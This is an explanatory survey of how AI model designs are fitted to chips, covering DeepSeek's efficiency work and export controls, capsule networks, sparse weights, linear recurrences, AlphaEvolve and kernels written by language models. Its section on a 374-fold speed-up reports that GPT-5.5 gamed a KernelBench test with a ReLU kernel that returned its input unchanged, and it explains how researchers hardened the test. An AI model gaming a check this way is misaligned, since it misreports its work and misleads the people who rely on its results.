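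The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the sum excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It covers only the chip rental for one successful run, so it also leaves out salaries. In one of the excluded tests, DeepSeek trained a 230-billion-weight model twice on 0.9 trillion tokens. Judging by its figures for V2, which is about the same size as the test model, this must have taken 7 to 8 per cent as much arithmetic as training V3.

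Most of V3's efficiency gain over conventional models comes from its mixture-of-experts design. V3 needs about 250 billion operations per training token, while LLaMA-3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, needs 2,448 billion. By comparison, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can at most double the speed.

### Requests to chip makers

DeepSeek asked chip makers to let matrix units apply a separate scaling factor to each small block of values. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs do this, but Nvidia announced the feature before DeepSeek published its report, so the request can't have prompted it. DeepSeek also wanted network cards that can use several networks at once, and Nvidia's ConnectX-8 supports four.

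DeepSeek also asked for dedicated circuits to handle communication, which would free the 20 groups of cores. In 2026, it was still doing this work in its own kernels and asking for faster signalling between GPUs.

DeepSeek also abandoned a new number format because it lacked hardware support. Its engineers had designed the format to store the logarithms of activations, and with 8 bits it was more accurate than the standard formats. But the GPU computes logarithms and exponentials slowly, so converting the numbers would have added 50 to 100 per cent to the communication time. The engineers suggested that future network hardware do the conversion.

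Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much V3's text generation would speed up with faster links. If each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, InfiniBand limits V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia's GB200 system, which connects 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second each way, would raise the limit to about 1,200. This figure is theoretical and ignores most other delays.

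By 2026 DeepSeek wanted only enough bandwidth to hide communication behind computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calculates that its largest model does 6,144 operations in an expert for every byte it sends. A chip that can do 2,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs about 325 gigabytes per second to hide all communication, and using more chip area for faster links would bring little benefit. The H800 is roughly that fast with 8-bit numbers, but its NVLink and InfiniBand connections are both well below 325 gigabytes per second.

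### Sparse attention in DeepSeek-V4

V4 comes in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and Flash with 284 billion, and can handle texts of a million tokens. If it needed as much cache per token as V3, one such text would take 70 gigabytes.

V4 saves memory by merging the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries. Some of its layers merge a few tokens at a time, and a small scoring network picks the most relevant entries for each new token. The others merge many more tokens and read every entry. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers of V4-Flash read the 512 highest-scoring entries, and 20 read every entry in a cache that has one per 128 tokens, or about 7,800 for a million tokens. Both kinds of layer also read the most recent tokens uncompressed.

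At a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations per token and 10 per cent of the cache that V3.2, an intermediate model, needs. Unlike FlashAttention, V4's layers skip part of the text or represent it in less detail, so the model must be trained with them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor that compresses the cache further.

V4 also dropped the four-server limit, which DeepSeek had built into V3's routing because of the hardware. Better software had made the limit unnecessary. A new kernel divides the experts into small groups and starts calculating for one group while the next group's tokens are still arriving. In serving tests, it was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as separate kernels for communication and calculation.

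### Training with 4-bit numbers

NVFP4, the 4-bit format of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, can represent only eight magnitudes, from 0 to 6, so each group of 16 numbers gets its own scale. Even then, any number less than 1/24 the size of the largest in its group rounds to zero.

Nvidia published a training recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion weights and found that this recipe ended with a loss about 0.9 per cent higher than 16-bit training. Its additional corrections reduced the gap to 0.6 per cent. Both gaps are more than twice the 0.25 per cent upper limit that DeepSeek gave for 8-bit training, though the models and data differ. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared recipes on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for the largest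 runs.

DeepSeek used 4-bit numbers more cautiously in V4. It introduced them during post-training, mainly for the experts' weights, which then need half as much memory as they would at 8 bits. This doesn't speed up the arithmetic on current chips, which multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one at the same speed as two 8-bit numbers.

### The move to Huawei's chips

DeepSeek tested V4's new expert kernel on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. According to the Shenzhen government, a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips in June 2026 to post-train the 1.6-trillion-weight model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training usually takes far less computation than pre-training. Feng (2026) notes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips serve models well but still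 struggle with training.

In September DeepSeek released versions of its main kernel libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. In December it added the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on these chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It also reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes this as a possible step from serving models to full training.

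### Did export controls make DeepSeek efficient?

People often cite V3 to argue that export controls backfired by forcing a Chinese company to become efficient. The controls did shape some of its engineering. DeepSeek avoided splitting layers across GPUs because its export-compliant chips had slower NVLink, and it had far fewer GPUs than its network could have connected.

But most of V3's savings have little to do with what Nvidia removed from the H800. Compressed attention saves memory, which the 2022 rule did not restrict. Google had built large mixture-of-experts models on its own TPUs by 2020, and Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training before V3. Even limiting each token to four servers is a weak example of designing around the restrictions, because it takes advantage of NVLink being faster than InfiniBand, which is also true of the unrestricted H100. NVLink is about four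 times as fast on the H800 and about nine times as fast on the H100, so the limit would have been at least as attractive there.

A shortage of chips more plausibly pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency than slow links did. With 16,384 GPUs, the same training run could have taken about one week instead of eight, and DeepSeek might have put less work into its kernels. But a company with more GPUs saves more money from each percentage point of utilisation, so it also has good reasons to do that work. We can't observe what DeepSeek would have done without export controls, and the largest American laboratories publish too little about their training to show whether they were already using similar methods. The evidence suggests that export controls affected DeepSeek's methods for improving efficiency more than its decision to pursue it.

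The influence of export controls on DeepSeek's choice of chips is much clearer. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) write that DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs, while Huawei lacks a leading laboratory to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek would have much less reason to rewrite its kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips if it could buy as many Nvidia GPUs as it wanted.

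## Capsule networks, sparse weights and recurrent networks on unsuitable chips

DeepSeek could adapt its models to a restricted GPU because the models still spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. Other methods need operations that accelerators run inefficiently, such as thousands of tiny multiplications, irregular memory access or long chains of dependent steps. Most researchers dropped capsule networks. Researchers still use sparse weights and recurrent networks, but in forms that suit the chips better.

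### What a capsule network computes

A capsule outputs a vector, which is a list of numbers, whereas a unit in an ordinary neural network outputs one number. In the design that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) introduced in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, the vector's length gives the probability that an object or part is in the image, and its direction describes properties such as position, size and tilt. The designers hoped this information would help a network recognise objects from unfamiliar angles.

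A "squash" function keeps the vector's length below 1 by changing a length s to s² ÷ (1 + s²). It shrinks a length of 3 to 0.9, and a length of 0.1 to about 0.01.

Each capsule in one layer predicts the output of every capsule in the next, using a separate weight matrix for each pair. A procedure called routing then sets how much each prediction counts. Every lower capsule starts by dividing its influence equally among the higher capsules. Each higher capsule adds up the weighted predictions and squashes the sum. If a prediction points the same way as the result, its score rises and it gets a larger share in the next round. For example, if a lower capsule's predictions score 0.8 for capsule A and −0.2 for capsule B, softmax changes its shares from 50 per cent each to 73 per cent for A and 27 per cent for B.

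The network for handwritten digits has 1,152 lower capsules with 8 numbers each and 10 digit capsules with 16 each, so it needs 11,520 separate multiplications by 16-by-8 matrices. With 100 images in a batch and 32-bit numbers, each multiplication does about 2.5 operations per byte. Routing does only 0.5, because it reads every prediction twice per round and does one multiplication and one addition per number on each read. Both figures are far below a GPU's ridge point, and the three routing rounds have to run one after another.

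The network misclassified 0.25 per cent of digits, compared with 0.39 per cent for a convolutional network with four times as many weights. Routing contributed little to this improvement, as the error was 0.29 per cent with one round instead of three. Without an extra training task of redrawing the digit, more rounds didn't help at all. Routing helped more with pairs of overlapping digits, where using three rounds instead of one cut the error from 7.5 to 5.2 per cent.

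### Compiling capsules for a GPU

Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google had difficulty working on convolutional capsules, which slide across an image like ordinary filters. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they argue that accelerators favour large, heavily tuned kernels, and that relying on these kernels makes new ideas harder to explore.

According to Adrian Colyer's summary of *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, the capsule operations ran reasonably efficiently on a CPU. For accelerators, Barham and Isard considered tools such as Tensor Comprehensions and PlaidML, which generate a kernel from a description of a calculation. They tested an ordinary convolution because well-tuned kernels for it already existed. After an hour's search, the generated kernel was still 8 times slower than the well-tuned ones.

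After searching for about 17 minutes, Tensor Comprehensions found a version of one capsule kernel that outperformed hand-tuned CUDA code. But a model contains many kernels, and a researcher who changes the design may have to repeat the search for each one.

The easiest and fastest approach overall was to build capsules from operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already supported. This required copying and rearranging the data to fit existing kernels, which moved about a hundred times more data than necessary. Compilers did not solve the problem because each tuned kernel accepts only a few memory layouts. XLA chose a layout for expensive operations such as convolution, then added steps to rearrange the data wherever neighbouring operations needed different layouts.

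Ordinary inefficient code also made capsule networks slow. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang of Princeton started from the most popular PyTorch version of the digit network. They reordered a matrix multiplication, removed needless rearrangements from the softmax and merged eight convolutions into one. These changes required no new kernels and cut the training time for 100 images from 0.203 to 0.093 seconds, a 2.2-fold speed-up.

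The generated kernels helped only when the network was already trained. Some ran the forward pass 4 to 7 times as fast as PyTorch's kernels, mostly because they fused several steps. But the kernel for routing's weighted sum was 8 times slower when the backward pass was included, and the search for another kernel never finished. The useful kernels made image classification 3.8 times as fast as in the original program, compared with 2.9 times from the PyTorch changes alone.

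### Did capsules fail on merit?

Slow software made capsule networks harder to study, but later experiments also showed faults in the method itself. In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) tested five routing algorithms and found that they often did worse than assigning equal or random connection strengths. Unsuitable chips can't explain this result, because a network without routing also takes less computation to run.

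Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained 121 capsule designs for *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*. Routing is meant to assemble parts into different objects in different images, but in the middle layers it hardly changed from one image to the next. In a network with 16 capsules per layer, only about six in the fourth layer were ever active. The gradients for training the others had shrunk almost to zero.

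The same paper reports that the best capsule variant reached 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, while the best transformers and convolutional networks reached about 90 per cent. This comparison is less conclusive because the leading networks were much larger and learned from far more images. Faster kernels might have let researchers train larger capsule networks, but would not have corrected the routing, which was no better than chance.

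A few groups continue to work on capsules. In *Masked Capsule Autoencoders*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2024) improved accuracy by 9 per cent on a ten-class image set by first training the network to fill in hidden parts of images. They still describe existing capsule models as unable to scale to modern tasks.

*FastCaps* (Rahoof, Chaturvedi and Shafique, 2025) moved the digit network to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The original network processed 5 images per second. Removing more than 99 per cent of the weights in the pruned layers raised this to 82, and simplifying routing and running more of it in parallel raised it to 1,351. Each change made the network about 16 times as fast, with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. Suitable circuits can therefore run capsules quickly, but the tests covered only small images of digits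 and clothing, and manufacturers never adapted mainstream accelerators for capsules.

### Why scattered zeros save little time

Many weights in a trained network hardly affect its output, so engineers can prune them by setting them to zero. Multiplying by zero is wasted work, so a network whose weights are 90 per cent zeros should in principle need a tenth of the arithmetic.

A program that skips zeros has to record where the remaining weights are. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021) of Nvidia explain in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* that an 8-bit weight may need a 16-bit position, which triples the storage it takes up. Pruning then saves memory only if it removes more than two thirds of the weights. A GPU also fetches memory in blocks, and scattered reads use only part of each block. Its matrix units work on complete tiles, so a zero inside a tile takes as long to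 process as any other number. Networks with 95 per cent of their weights set to zero have sometimes run slower than they did before pruning.

Removing whole blocks or filters leaves smaller dense matrices, which GPUs handle well, but this lowers accuracy because a block usually contains some useful weights. Mishra and colleagues cite a version of the image classifier ResNet-50 that ran twice as fast with whole channels removed but was nearly 1.5 per cent less accurate.

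### Two weights in every four

As a compromise, Nvidia gave its A100 GPU of 2020 Sparse Tensor Cores, which double the peak speed of matrix multiplication if at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. For example, the chip stores the weights (5, 0, 0, 2) as 5 and 2, plus two bits to record the position of each. If the inputs are (1, 2, 3, 4), it selects the first and last inputs and calculates 5×1 + 2×4 = 13, which takes two multiplications instead of four.

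Four 16-bit weights normally take 64 bits, but the compressed form takes 2 × 16 + 2 × 2 = 36 bits. A memory-bound multiplication can therefore become at most 1.78 times as fast. In Nvidia's tests with 8-bit numbers, large multiplications came close to the full twofold speedup, while smaller ones gained less.

To preserve accuracy, Mishra and colleagues trained each network normally, removed the two smallest weights from every group of four and repeated the whole training run with the zeros fixed. Small networks lost accuracy even so, unless the team first reordered the columns of the weight matrices to spread out the large weights:

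| Network | All weights | Two in four | Two in four, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.2% | not needed |
| MobileNet v2 | 71.6% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| SqueezeNet v1.0 | 58.1% | 54.1% | 58.4% |

BERT-large, a language model, also kept its score of 91.9 on a question-answering test. However, the second run doubles the training time and speeds up only the finished network, so it is worthwhile only if a company uses the network heavily.

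Retraining a large language model is far more expensive, so engineers often prune these models without it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the results in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. These figures are for a pruning method called RIA:

| Weights removed | Llama 7B | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 4.9 |
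| 50%, anywhere | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| 50%, two in every four | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 60%, anywhere | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| 70%, anywhere | 68.8 | 52.0 |

Removing weights in the fixed pattern did more damage than removing a larger share of them freely. A language model that isn't retrained therefore loses much of its quality when it is pruned in the pattern the chip supports, and it can't tolerate the very high sparsity at which ordinary sparse kernels become worthwhile.

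### Faster kernels for irregular zeros

Lu and colleagues report that no earlier GPU kernel was faster than dense multiplication when half the weights were scattered zeros. Their kernel moves surplus weights into empty places so that most of the matrix fits the two-in-four pattern. If half the weights are zero at random, each group of four has an average surplus of 0.375 non-zero weights, or about 19 per cent of all non-zero weights. In the pruned models, the kernel had to move 17.7 per cent. It records each move compactly, and ordinary GPU cores restore the correct positions while the matrix units work on another tile.

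On an H100, this beat dense multiplication when a model generated text for a small batch of users, but it was slower for reading long prompts, which is compute-bound. OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, generated text up to 41 per cent faster than with an earlier sparse system, Flash-LLM, and used about 21 per cent less memory than the dense version.

Other kernels also skip zeros in the activations. *Celty* (2026) skips zeros in both weights and activations when serving one user at a time. On average, it was 1.49 times as fast as dense multiplication when both were 50 per cent zeros and 2.19 times as fast when both were 70 per cent zeros. At 30 per cent zeros, it was slower than dense multiplication on smaller layers. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) introduces a format in which one multiplication packs its non-zero results tile by tile as it writes them,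 so that the next multiplication can skip the zeros.

Sparse weights still run faster when the zeros come in larger blocks. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) replaces a weight matrix with a sparse matrix, in which 5 per cent of the entries are non-zero, and the product of two thin dense matrices. Together they need about a quarter of the original arithmetic, so the speed-up could be roughly four times. A custom GPU kernel achieved speed-ups of 1.49 times with blocks of 16 by 16 weights, 1.87 times with 32 by 32 and 2.33 times with 64 by 64. PyTorch's own block-sparse kernel was slower than dense multiplication at all three sizes.

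Nvidia added circuits for one regular pattern of sparse weights, and engineers pruned their networks to match. Mixture-of-experts models go further by skipping entire sub-networks and using ordinary dense matrices for the rest.

### Why recurrent networks train slowly

A recurrent network updates its running summary of the sequence, or state, at every step. In a simple version, the new state is

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t))

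where x(t) is the current input, W and U are weight matrices, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network can calculate U x(t) for the whole sequence at once. It can't do the same for W h(t−1), because each state depends on the one before.

With 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, a recurrent network multiplies its weight matrix W by 32 states at each of 1,024 steps. The steps must run in order because each needs the previous result, and each multiplication is too small to use the chip's matrix units well.

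A transformer has no such chain within a layer. During training the whole text is already known, so each layer can use a causal mask and process all 32,768 tokens in one large multiplication. Only generation has to go token by token, and the recurrent network has the advantage there because its state stays the same size while a transformer's KV cache grows with every token.

### Combining steps with a parallel scan

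The chain can be broken if the network drops the tanh between steps. Suppose each number in the state follows

h(t) = a(t)h(t−1) + b(t)

where a(t) and b(t) depend on the input but not on the earlier state. Substituting the first step into the second gives

h(2) = a₂(a₁h(0) + b₁) + b₂ = a₁a₂h(0) + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

The steps (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) combine into one step of the same form, (a₁a₂, a₂b₁ + b₂). A chip can therefore combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4, then combine the results.

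For example, starting from a state of 0, calculating the four steps (2, 1), (3, 0), (1, 4) and (2, 1) in order gives the states 1, 3, 7 and 15. Combining the first two steps gives (6, 3), and combining the last two gives (2, 9). Combining these two results gives (12, 2×3 + 9) = (12, 15), so the final state is again 15.

This procedure is called a parallel scan. For 1,024 steps, it computes the last state in 10 rounds and the states in between in about 10 more. It does roughly three times as much arithmetic as the step-by-step calculation, but needs only about 20 sequential rounds instead of 1,024. In 2018 Eric Martin and Chris Cundy used it to make several linear recurrent networks up to 9 times as fast.

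Two restrictions make the scan practical. The tanh must be removed from the recurrence, because two steps with a tanh between them don't reduce to one step of the same form. Each number in the state should also have its own a(t). If a(t) were a full matrix that mixed them, combining two steps would require multiplying two matrices, which takes far more computation than multiplying a matrix by a state. Networks make up for the lost flexibility by putting non-linear functions between layers instead of between time steps.

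### Mamba and linear attention

In 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a state-space model, which is a type of network built on such linear steps. Earlier state-space models used the same a and b for every token. Mamba calculates them from the current token, so it can keep important information and discard the rest.

Each channel in Mamba has a state of 16 numbers. Writing all these states to off-chip memory would move 16 times as much data as writing the layer's output. The kernel therefore keeps the states on the chip and recalculates them for the backward pass, as FlashAttention does with its intermediate results. Gu and Dao found that it was 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard scan in PyTorch. It was also faster than FlashAttention-2 on sequences longer than about 2,000 tokens, and Mamba generated text at 4 to 5 times the throughput of a transformer of similar size. A Mamba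 model with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice as large on language tests.

Linear attention arrives at a similar calculation from the transformer's side. Without the softmax, a layer doesn't have to compare each query with every earlier key separately. It can add up the products of keys and values in a single matrix S:

S(t) = S(t−1) + k(t)v(t)ᵀ

Multiplying S by a query gives the output. This is a linear recurrence with a = 1. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary KV cache holds for 64 tokens. After 128,000 tokens, the cache is 2,000 times as large as S.

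Linear attention can also use a GPU's matrix units during training by dividing the text into chunks, calculating each chunk as a small masked matrix multiplication and passing only S from one chunk to the next. Dao and Gu redesigned Mamba in 2024 to work this way. Mamba-2 uses the same a(t) for a whole head instead of one for each number in its state. This makes the model less flexible but turns most of the scan into matrix multiplications. The new calculation ran 2 to 8 times as fast as the original Mamba's scan and allowed a much larger state.

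### Hybrid models

A state of fixed size can't store every detail of a long text. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared models with 8 billion weights trained on the same data. The pure Mamba models did well on many tests but fell behind the transformer when they had to copy text exactly or learn from examples in the prompt. A hybrid in which only 7 per cent of layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. The team predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to 8 times as fast as the transformer.

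Larger hybrids followed, including Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025. It has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. Before storing a new value, the linear layers partly erase what their state already holds for a similar key. Kimi Linear used a KV cache up to 75 per cent smaller than a comparable full-attention model's and generated text up to 6 times as fast with a million tokens of context. Moonshot trained both models with the same recipe and reported better results for the hybrid on short and long texts. On RULER, a test of recall from long texts, Kimi Linear scored 84.3 at 128,000 tokens.

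Alibaba used the same three-to-one ratio in Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. Alibaba reports that the 397-billion-weight version generates text 3.5 times as fast as an earlier 235-billion-weight model when the context is 32,000 tokens long, and 7.2 times as fast when it is 256,000. The new model also uses fewer weights per token, 17 billion compared with 22 billion, so not all of the gain comes from linear attention. The larger gain on longer texts is consistent with a smaller cache.

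MiniMax used mostly linear attention in its M1 model of June 2025 but returned to full attention for M2 four months later. The company said that its hybrid models had shown weaknesses in complex reasoning at larger scale, and that software for linear attention was less mature than software for full attention.

In this case, researchers adapted the method to the existing chip. They removed the non-linear step that had forced recurrent networks to compute their steps in sequence, then reorganised the remaining calculation around matrix units that Nvidia had built for other models. The hybrids also keep some of the attention layers that recurrent designs were meant to replace.

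### Logic on an arithmetic chip

Tsetlin machines learn logical rules instead of numerical weights. A rule, or clause, might recognise contexts for the word "space" by checking that "vehicle" is present and "recipe" is absent. Every possible condition has a small counter, and the clause includes only the conditions whose counters are above a threshold. Training raises and lowers the counters, mostly with operations such as AND and XOR, which a GPU's matrix units do not speed up.

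Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *FastOmniTMAE*, trained the same word-representation model on several machines. Each CPU figure is for a single core or thread:

| Machine | CPU | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 87 s | 493 s (H100 GPU) |
| Core i9 workstation | 58 s | 262 s (built-in graphics) |
| ZCU104 board | 849 s | 120 s (FPGA) |

The H100 took more than five times as long as one of the server's 224 CPU threads. The FPGA, with 12 copies of a circuit designed for the task, was four times as fast as the H100, but one thread of the workstation was twice as fast as the FPGA.

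Kadhim and colleagues blame the mismatch between logical operations and a GPU designed for floating-point arithmetic. That can be only part of the explanation, because even without its matrix units, an H100 can do far more logical operations per second than one CPU thread. The model had only 32 clauses, so the GPU may have had too little parallel work, or the GPU code may have been inefficient.

They also changed the method, which previously had to evaluate every clause and add up the results before it could update any of them. Removing this step made training 5.5 times as fast in one test and 1.2 times as fast in another, with similar quality. The resulting word representations agreed with human judgements of similarity about as well as those of FastText, a method from 2017, so the experiment doesn't show that better chips would make Tsetlin machines competitive with today's language models.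 So far, the hardware built for Tsetlin machines consists of FPGA designs and small custom chips, mostly for low-power devices.

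## Automated search for kernels, models and chips

Fitting software to a chip takes a lot of trial and error, which a program can do if it can build and score each candidate. Engineers first automated the choice of tile sizes and then parts of model design. Since 2025, language models have written whole kernels and proposed changes to chips.

### Auto-tuning and hardware-aware model search

Even a simple kernel can have many versions. Ding and Shang list the choices for one tiled matrix multiplication: five sizes for each side of the output tile, four for its depth, three numbers of buffers, three distances for loading data ahead, and an optional synchronisation step. That makes 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,800 combinations, many of which are invalid or don't fit on the chip. Which one is fastest depends on the chip and the matrices.

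An auto-tuner generates such versions, times them on the chip and keeps the fastest. ATLAS did this for matrix routines on CPUs in the 1990s. TVM, a compiler that Tianqi Chen and colleagues published in 2018, extended the idea to whole neural networks on CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. The programmer states what to calculate, and TVM varies the tiles, the order of the loops and the use of vector instructions. Timing every version would take too long, so TVM trains a small model on the versions it has already timed and uses that model to choose which to time next. Chen's team reported speed-ups of 1.2 to 3.8 times over frameworks that relied on hand-tuned libraries.

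TVM leaves the network itself alone. Hardware-aware architecture search varies the network too, and includes its speed on a particular device in the objective. Google's MnasNet (2018) ran each candidate network on a mobile phone and scored it by

score = accuracy × (latency ÷ target latency)^(−0.07)

Doubling the latency multiplies the score by 2^(−0.07) = 0.95, so a network that is twice as slow has to be about 5 per cent more accurate to get the same score. The search measures latency directly, so it doesn't favour a network that needs few operations but runs them slowly.

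*A3C3* (Yildirim, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes two later systems. One of them, SkyNet, detects objects in drone images. Its design started from small groups of layers that its designers had tested on an Nvidia embedded GPU and an FPGA. The search then chose the width of each layer and where the network shrinks the image. It settled on only three shrinking steps, which preserved detail. This mattered because nearly a third of the objects covered less than 1 per cent of the picture.

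EDD, the other system, turns discrete choices into adjustable mixtures. If one block takes 2 milliseconds and another takes 5, a mixture of 60 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second has an estimated latency of 3.2 milliseconds. The search can gradually shift the mixture towards the better block using the same gradient method that trains the weights. EDD treats the number of bits and the hardware settings in the same way. On an FPGA, those settings change the circuit itself, so the search is co-design in the strict sense.

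### AlphaEvolve

All these searches choose from options that people listed in advance. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Google DeepMind that instead uses language models to write new code. An engineer supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator that can score any version. The agent shows earlier programs to Google's Gemini models, which propose edits. The evaluator runs the edited programs, and the agent stores the best correct ones in a database that it draws on for its next prompts. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the database preserves variety with techniques such as separate populations, so the search doesn't depend only on the best program so far.

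Google used AlphaEvolve on a matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the tile sizes for any input shape. Engineers had previously written such rules by hand. Google collected input shapes that the kernel's users needed, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for testing. The evaluator timed each rule on real TPUs. It didn't have to check the arithmetic, because changing the tile size leaves the multiplication mathematically unchanged.

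Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the winning rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. If that average held during the training run, the kernel had originally taken about 5 per cent of the total time, which is the most that any speed-up of it could save. The announcement also reports a speed-up of up to 32.5 per cent for a FlashAttention kernel on GPUs, where AlphaEvolve edited low-level code that a compiler had already optimised.

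AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. The faster Gemini kernel does not use this result. It is faster because it splits the same multiplications into better-sized pieces.

AlphaEvolve's first contribution to a chip was a small one, a rewrite of the description of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit that removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked that the circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming chip. Software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving, so the chip would probably have been no larger without AlphaEvolve.

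A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In it, chief scientist Jeff Dean says Google built one of the agent's proposals, a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit, into the silicon. Google gives no figures for the area or power saved, so the effect on the whole chip is unknown. Google Cloud has sold AlphaEvolve as a generally available service since July 2026, according to the updated version of Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

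### Kernels written by language models in 2026

Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5.1 the public source code of seven biology models. Mythos wrote custom kernels and changed the code to store intermediate results for reuse, which made the models 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast on an H100 with identical outputs, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The largest gain was for ProGen2, a protein model with 6.4 billion weights. Anthropic compared each model with its original implementation, which biologists may never have tuned for speed, and didn't separate the effect of the kernels from that of the stored results.

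Ding and Shang's tests show how much the comparison matters. A language-model agent wrote program families for one layer of Qwen3-8B, partly from existing optimised components, and a mathematical solver chose the tile sizes and similar settings. They ran the result on Nvidia's GB10 chip against ordinary PyTorch code and against SGLang, a program that companies use to serve language models:

| Task | PyTorch | SGLang | Agent's version | Gain over PyTorch | Gain over SGLang |
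|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a prompt of 128 tokens | 2.21 ms | 1.92 ms | 1.80 ms | 1.23× | 1.07× |
| Read a prompt of 4,096 tokens | 153.9 ms | 22.8 ms | 21.0 ms | 7.34× | 1.09× |
| Generate a token after 4,096 | 2.98 ms | 1.84 ms | 1.74 ms | 1.71× | 1.06× |

The same program is more than seven times as fast as one baseline and 9 per cent faster than the other, and only the second figure matters to a company that already uses SGLang.

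In another test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built an attention kernel from plain PyTorch code. With Ding and Shang's method, it cut the time for a history of 4,096 tokens from 783 to 15.7 microseconds, about the same as FlashInfer, a library of tuned kernels. When the model wrote and timed code without their method, it cut the time to 30.0 microseconds. They ran each version only once, and most of the method's advantage came from the program the model happened to write, so the comparison is weak evidence that the method helps. The test does show that a language model can now start from naive code and match an expert library.

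### A 374-fold speed-up that skipped the work

KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing problems, scores a model by how much faster its kernels run than PyTorch. One problem is to write a kernel for ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the shape used in the test. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing, so the kernel passed with a reported speed-up of 374 times.

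Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found this case and repaired the test by running each kernel on the original inputs, on inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on inputs with the sign reversed. The fake ReLU fails the repaired test because it returns −0.5 for an input of −0.5 instead of 0.

They also strengthened the baseline. KernelBench had run PyTorch in full 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves the GPU's matrix units unused. A single setting switches PyTorch to TF32, a shorter format that those units can process up to eight times as fast. With that setting off in the baseline, a model could get a large "speed-up" by turning it on and calling Nvidia's standard matrix library.

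GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the old rules and 0.88 times under the new ones, where none of the other six models did better. For problems that combine several operations, almost the whole drop came from the change in baseline. GPT-5.5 fell from 1.67 to 0.88 when PyTorch used its matrix units, then to 0.85 when the extra inputs were added. The slow baseline therefore inflated the average more than cheating did, although cheating produced the most absurd single result.

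These tests understate what an agent can do with more attempts and feedback on speed. Each model wrote only five kernels per problem, without seeing how fast they ran, and newer models have appeared since Zhang's team ran the tests in May 2026. The average also understates how useful the kernels are, because an engineer can keep those that beat PyTorch and discard the rest. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 65 per cent of the problems with several operations.

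Narrow input shapes are harder to rule out, because writing a kernel for one known size is a legitimate way to gain speed. Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed for this reason. But a service receives prompts of many lengths. When Ding and Shang put their faster layers into a complete serving program, the first token of the answer took about 5 per cent less time to arrive for long prompts and 6 per cent more for prompts of 512 tokens.

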